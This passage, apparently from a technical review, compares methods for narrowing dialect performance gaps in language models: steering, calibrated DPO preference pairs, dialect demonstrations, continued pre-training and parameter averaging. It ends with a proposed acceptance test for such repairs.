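Vector steering was at least as good as neuron steering in every row. Elozeiri and colleagues explain this by showing that the selected neurons account for only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction. But the plain instruction did clearly better than vector steering on ALLaM, and better on both models in Saudi and Syrian Arabic. On this measure, there is little reason to steer a model that will follow an instruction.

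Steering looked better when people judged the replies. On ALLaM, it raised the average rating for fluency, coherence and authenticity in all four dialects, for example from 3.70 to 4.23 out of 5 in Egyptian. The raters didn't see any replies produced by the plain instruction, so we can't compare the two methods. On Fanar, steering lowered the average rating for Moroccan replies from 3.01 to 2.66. They sounded more Moroccan, but the raters found them less fluent and less coherent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored replies on the same scales, the Moroccan average rose from 2.94 to 4.06, so a team that relied on an AI judge would have adopted a repair that people had rated as worse.

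In the harder test, the prompt was in standard Arabic and the model was asked to reply in dialect. Neuron steering had an ADI2 score of zero. Vector steering reached 0.293 for Moroccan and 0.215 for Egyptian on ALLaM, but only 0.102 and 0.059 on Fanar.

### Adding preference pairs

Preference tuning weakened convergence to British spelling and informal English, so it seems a natural stage for teaching a model to adapt. Kou and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B after SFT and repeated its DPO stage with 120,000 of the original preference pairs plus some new ones. In each new pair, the rejected answer was in standard English, and the preferred one was the same answer with AAE or Singlish features added. A control run used the same number of extra pairs, all in standard English.

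The new pairs left out some dialect features and two whole varieties, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. If the model also used more of the features missing from these pairs, it must have learned something more general than a list of words.

Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on these held-out features. At 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the convergence ratio rose above the control in all four runs, by 0.023 to 0.090. That is a small gain for so much data, since a ratio of 1 would mean the replies differ as much as the requests do.

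The side effects outweighed the gain. Users who wrote in standard English now got replies with up to one dialect feature per 100 words. Singlish users got replies with 1.07 to 9.47 times their own rate of the trained features, depending on the run, while AAE speakers got replies with less than half of theirs. The new pairs only rewarded more dialect, so they set no upper limit on how much the model should use.

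### Calibrated accommodation pairs

Kou and colleagues then designed a set of pairs that also penalizes too much dialect. They start from the model's own standard English reply and write two dialect versions of it. The matched version uses dialect features about as often as the user does, and the heavy version uses them in every sentence. For an AAE speaker who writes "y'all" once, the three might look like this (the example is invented):

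- Standard: "You could both skip the theater this month. Your sister isn't going to mind."
- Matched: "Y'all could skip the theater this month. Your sister isn't going to mind."
- Heavy: "Y'all could skip the theater this month. Your sister ain't gon mind."

From these they build three types of pair, half of them of the type in the top row and a quarter of each of the others:

| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Fault it discourages |
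|---|---|---|---|
| AAE or Singlish | Matched | Standard | Ignoring the user's variety |
| AAE or Singlish | Matched | Heavy | Overdoing it |
| Standard English | Standard | Heavy | Imposing dialect |

On OLMo 2 1B, this raised convergence on held-out features by 0.173 over the control (95% interval 0.138 to 0.207). Convergence on the two held-out varieties rose by 0.150. Replies to standard English users contained no detectable extra dialect, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

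That is four times the gain from the one-sided pairs, but the comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because Kou and colleagues had also fixed a formatting problem in the program that writes the pairs. When they rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the fixed program, the gain was 0.201. The calibrated pairs do keep the model from overusing dialect features. Its Singlish replies had 0.79 times the user's density of features after training on the calibrated pairs, compared with more than ten times after training on the rebuilt one-sided pairs.

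The team also trained versions with parts of the method removed or changed. All figures below are differences from the control, and the last two columns are dialect features per 100 words:

| Training | Held-out convergence | In replies to standard English users | After a request for standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated pairs | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Without the pairs against overdoing it | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
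| Without the pairs against imposing dialect | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| SFT on the matched replies instead | −0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Matched replies at 1.5 times the user's density | 0.340 | −0.01 | 1.61 |
| One-sided pairs, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |

The third row shows that the gain almost disappears without the pairs against imposing dialect, which is surprising because those pairs contain no dialect requests and never reward a dialect reply. Perhaps they teach the model that the right reply depends on who is asking, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation and used only two training runs.

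Kou and colleagues tested a repair to the demonstrations (the SFT row) by fine-tuning the model on the matched replies and then running DPO with ordinary pairs. The final model showed no benefit, and its score for following instructions dropped by 5.9 points. This was a single run, and we can't tell from it whether SFT failed to teach the habit or DPO erased it.

Before seeing any results, Kou and colleagues had fixed five criteria for success. The method passed on held-out convergence and on following instructions, and failed the other three:

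- Its density of dialect features had to be closer to the user's than with the original one-sided pairs. For AAE it was no closer (0.17 times the user's density, against 0.18), and for Singlish the runs varied too much to tell.
- Its replies had to track changes in the user's density more steeply than the one-sided pairs did. They had a slope of 0.19, against 3.61.
- It had to use no more dialect than the control when asked for standard English. It added 0.68 features per 100 words.

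The tracking failure is partly due to the criterion. The ideal slope is 1, and the one-sided pairs scored 3.61 by overshooting, so no well-behaved model could have passed. The failure on requests for standard English is more serious because it takes away a choice many users want.

The result also did not carry over to a larger model. On Qwen3-8B, the calibrated pairs raised held-out convergence by 0.017, just short of the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. Kou and colleagues trained all of the 1B model's parameters but used a lighter method on Qwen, so the difference could come from the method, the model or its size. Calibrated pairs are promising, but their one partial success so far was on a very small model. They are also designed to change only how the model writes, and nobody has checked whether they help it answer AAE questions correctly.

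### Adding dialect demonstrations

Oh and colleagues built a large set of conversations in nine national varieties of English, using rules that native linguists had checked. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on about 365,000 examples of two multiple-choice tasks: naming the dialect of a conversation and picking the reply written in the user's dialect. Accuracy on one-turn conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%, which was higher than that of any frontier model they tested.

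The training examples had the same format as the test and came from the same rules, so a large gain is unsurprising. The result on text that people had written or spoken, from the International Corpus of English, is a better guide. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at naming the dialect of that text rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. This is real progress, but a model that can name a dialect won't necessarily give its speakers better answers, and the study didn't measure whether answers improved.

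Training models to name dialects also made them worse at picking replies, by 10.6 points on average, but training them to pick replies made them better at naming dialects, by 16 to 19.5 points for Qwen3-8B on one-turn conversations. Oh and colleagues suspect that models can learn to name dialects from a few telltale words, while choosing between replies requires closer attention.

For a repair, the most useful part of the work may be the linguists' judgments about which features of their dialect a chatbot should use itself. For some dialects, they ruled out up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. Speakers of six varieties then compared replies with and without the rejected features. They preferred the replies without them in 81% of pairs and the replies with them in 4%. So demonstration prompts should contain the dialect as people write it, but the answers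 should contain much less of it, and a convergence ratio of 1 is probably the wrong target.

It is not yet known whether dialect demonstrations would close an accuracy gap. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did better on standard questions full of typing errors than on AAE questions, even when the mistyped text was harder for it to predict. They infer that making a model more familiar with AAE might not be enough. Their concern is reasonable, but they didn't train a model to test it.

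When a model judges people differently because of their dialect, the repair needs a different kind of training data. Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning trains a model to give the same judgement when only the dialect of a text changes. *Side-by-side comparison amplifies dialect bias in language models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from this training did not hold consistently when a model compared two texts directly. If an employer asks a chatbot to choose between two cover letters, a test that shows the model one letter at a time could miss the bias in that choice.

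### More base training

Continued pre-training gives a base model more text to predict before post-training begins, and that text doesn't have to be in the dialect. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* used ordinary web pages in German, Italian and Arabic and corrupted some of them, for example by adding, dropping or swapping letters. The idea is that a model trained on odd spellings will handle dialect spellings better.

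The base model was Llama 2 7B. Dialect scores rose by 3.0 points on average over nine tasks and five kinds of training text, and scores on the standard varieties rose by 0.79. But one of the five kinds was uncorrupted text, which alone raised dialect scores by about 2.8 points in the paper's results. Text with random letter changes raised them by about 4.3. Most of the average improvement therefore came from training on more German, Italian and Arabic, which made up little of Llama 2's original training data.

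Corruption helped most in German, where the dialects differ from the standard largely in spelling. On a test of recognizing what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, the average score for three German dialects rose from 61.1% to 65.4% with clean text and to 71.2% with letter changes. The standard German score rose from 94.2% to 95.5%. These scores come from small classifiers that read the base model's internal states. No one turned the improved models into chat models, so the gain might not survive post-training.

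Training on a dialect can widen the performance gap instead of narrowing it. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Quebec French and tested them on idioms from Quebec and from France. When the training text was informal, mostly forum posts, scores on Quebec idioms fell in eight of the nine models, with an average drop of 4 points. Scores on idioms from France rose in all nine, by an average of 5 points, so the gap widened by about 9 points.

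Formal text worked better, at least for CroissantLLM, a small French-English model whose score on Quebec idioms rose from 27.5 to 35.7. Nearly all of the gain came from old books by Quebec authors. Removing these books from a mixed set of training text cut the score from 33.7 to 28.3, while removing Wikipedia articles, which made up twice as much of the set as the books, did not change it. Doubling the amount of mixed text raised the score by only 0.1. By Khan and colleagues' figures, the other eight models gained about a point or less on average from formal text. They found that the benefit depends heavily on how much the model has already learned about the variety.

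CroissantLLM's improvement on idioms also came with a loss in another area. Its score on a test of yes-or-no questions about a French passage dropped from 56.2 to 37.7. Under the test's scoring method, a model that always chooses the more common answer scores between 33 and 40 if that answer is right 50% to 65% of the time. So CroissantLLM may have started answering "yes" to everything, rather than lost the ability to read. Either way, a team that looked only at the idiom test would have missed the drop.

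*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* cites *DiaLLM* as evidence that extra base training is important for adapting a model to a dialect. The Quebec results suggest checking the choice of text and the starting model before running that stage and the steps that must follow it.

### Preserving what the base model could do

If post-training itself widens the gaps, the team could try to change the model less. One way is to train the output layer first. This remedy for feature distortion worked on image classifiers but may help language models less.

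Another is to average the parameters of the base and tuned models:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Averaging the tuned model with its base model takes almost no compute, since it needs no training, so the team can try many values of λ. But it only makes sense where the base model did something better than the tuned one. In the invented two-feature model from the discussion of demonstrations, fine-tuning left an error of 0 on standard requests and 0.17 on dialect requests. Averaging that model equally with its base model raises the errors to 0.27 and 0.33, which shrinks the gap from 0.17 to 0.07 but leaves both groups worse off. Averaging is more promising for recovering something that post-training removed, such as British spelling in replies to British users.

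A third option is to add a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The texts in *D* matter most. Reinforcement learning and DPO already limit drift from a reference model, but almost all their prompts are in standard English, so they do little to preserve how the model handles anything else. A team would therefore want plenty of dialect text in *D*. Too strong a penalty would also preserve the base model's unwanted behaviors, such as continuing a question instead of answering it.

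There seem to be no published tests of these three methods on a gap between language varieties. The closest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who froze each model's original parameters and trained only a small add-on, a method called LoRA. CroissantLLM's reading score still collapsed. Freezing the original parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old behaviour, although it does let a team remove the add-on later.

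### An acceptance test

Suppose a team tries two repairs on the chat model from the opening example, with these numbers of usable answers per 100 requests:

| Invented example | Standard English | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Repair A | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| Repair B | 80 | 73 | 7 |

Repair B plainly produces the better model, even though it leaves a much larger gap than repair A. Repair A narrows the gap only by giving everyone else 13 fewer good answers, and it doesn't help any AAE speakers.

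In practice, a repair can narrow the gap partly by lowering the score on the standard variety. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* tested whether models could pick out details in German requests, such as the time for an alarm. Training with letter changes cut the gap from 16.1 points to 9.9, but about a third of that reduction came from a fall in the standard German score, from 30.8 to 28.6.

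The team should therefore decide in advance how much the neglected group must gain and how much the reference group may lose. The test must also be able to detect a loss of that size. If a repair changes the outcome of 10% of requests, a test with 1,000 requests per group measures each group's change to within about 2 percentage points. Checking that standard English users lose no more than 1 point would take at least 4,000 requests per group.

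A full test would include these checks:

| Check | What the team runs | Reason to reject the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Level and gap | The same requests in each variety, before and after | The neglected group gains too little, or the reference group loses too much |
| Held-out varieties | Dialects and features that the repair didn't use | The gain appears only on what the model practised |
| Standard English users | A count of dialect features in their replies | Dialect appears without being asked for |
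| Requests for standard English | Dialect speakers who ask for a standard reply | The reply is still in dialect |
| General ability | Reading, maths and following instructions, each scored separately | Any one of them drops beyond the agreed limit |

Rules are good enough for generating training pairs, but people who speak the varieties should write at least some of the test requests. They should also rate a sample of the replies, since an AI judge can reward dialect features in text that speakers find clumsy. If the team makes the repair before the last training stage, it has to run the whole test on the finished chat model, because later training can undo the repair.
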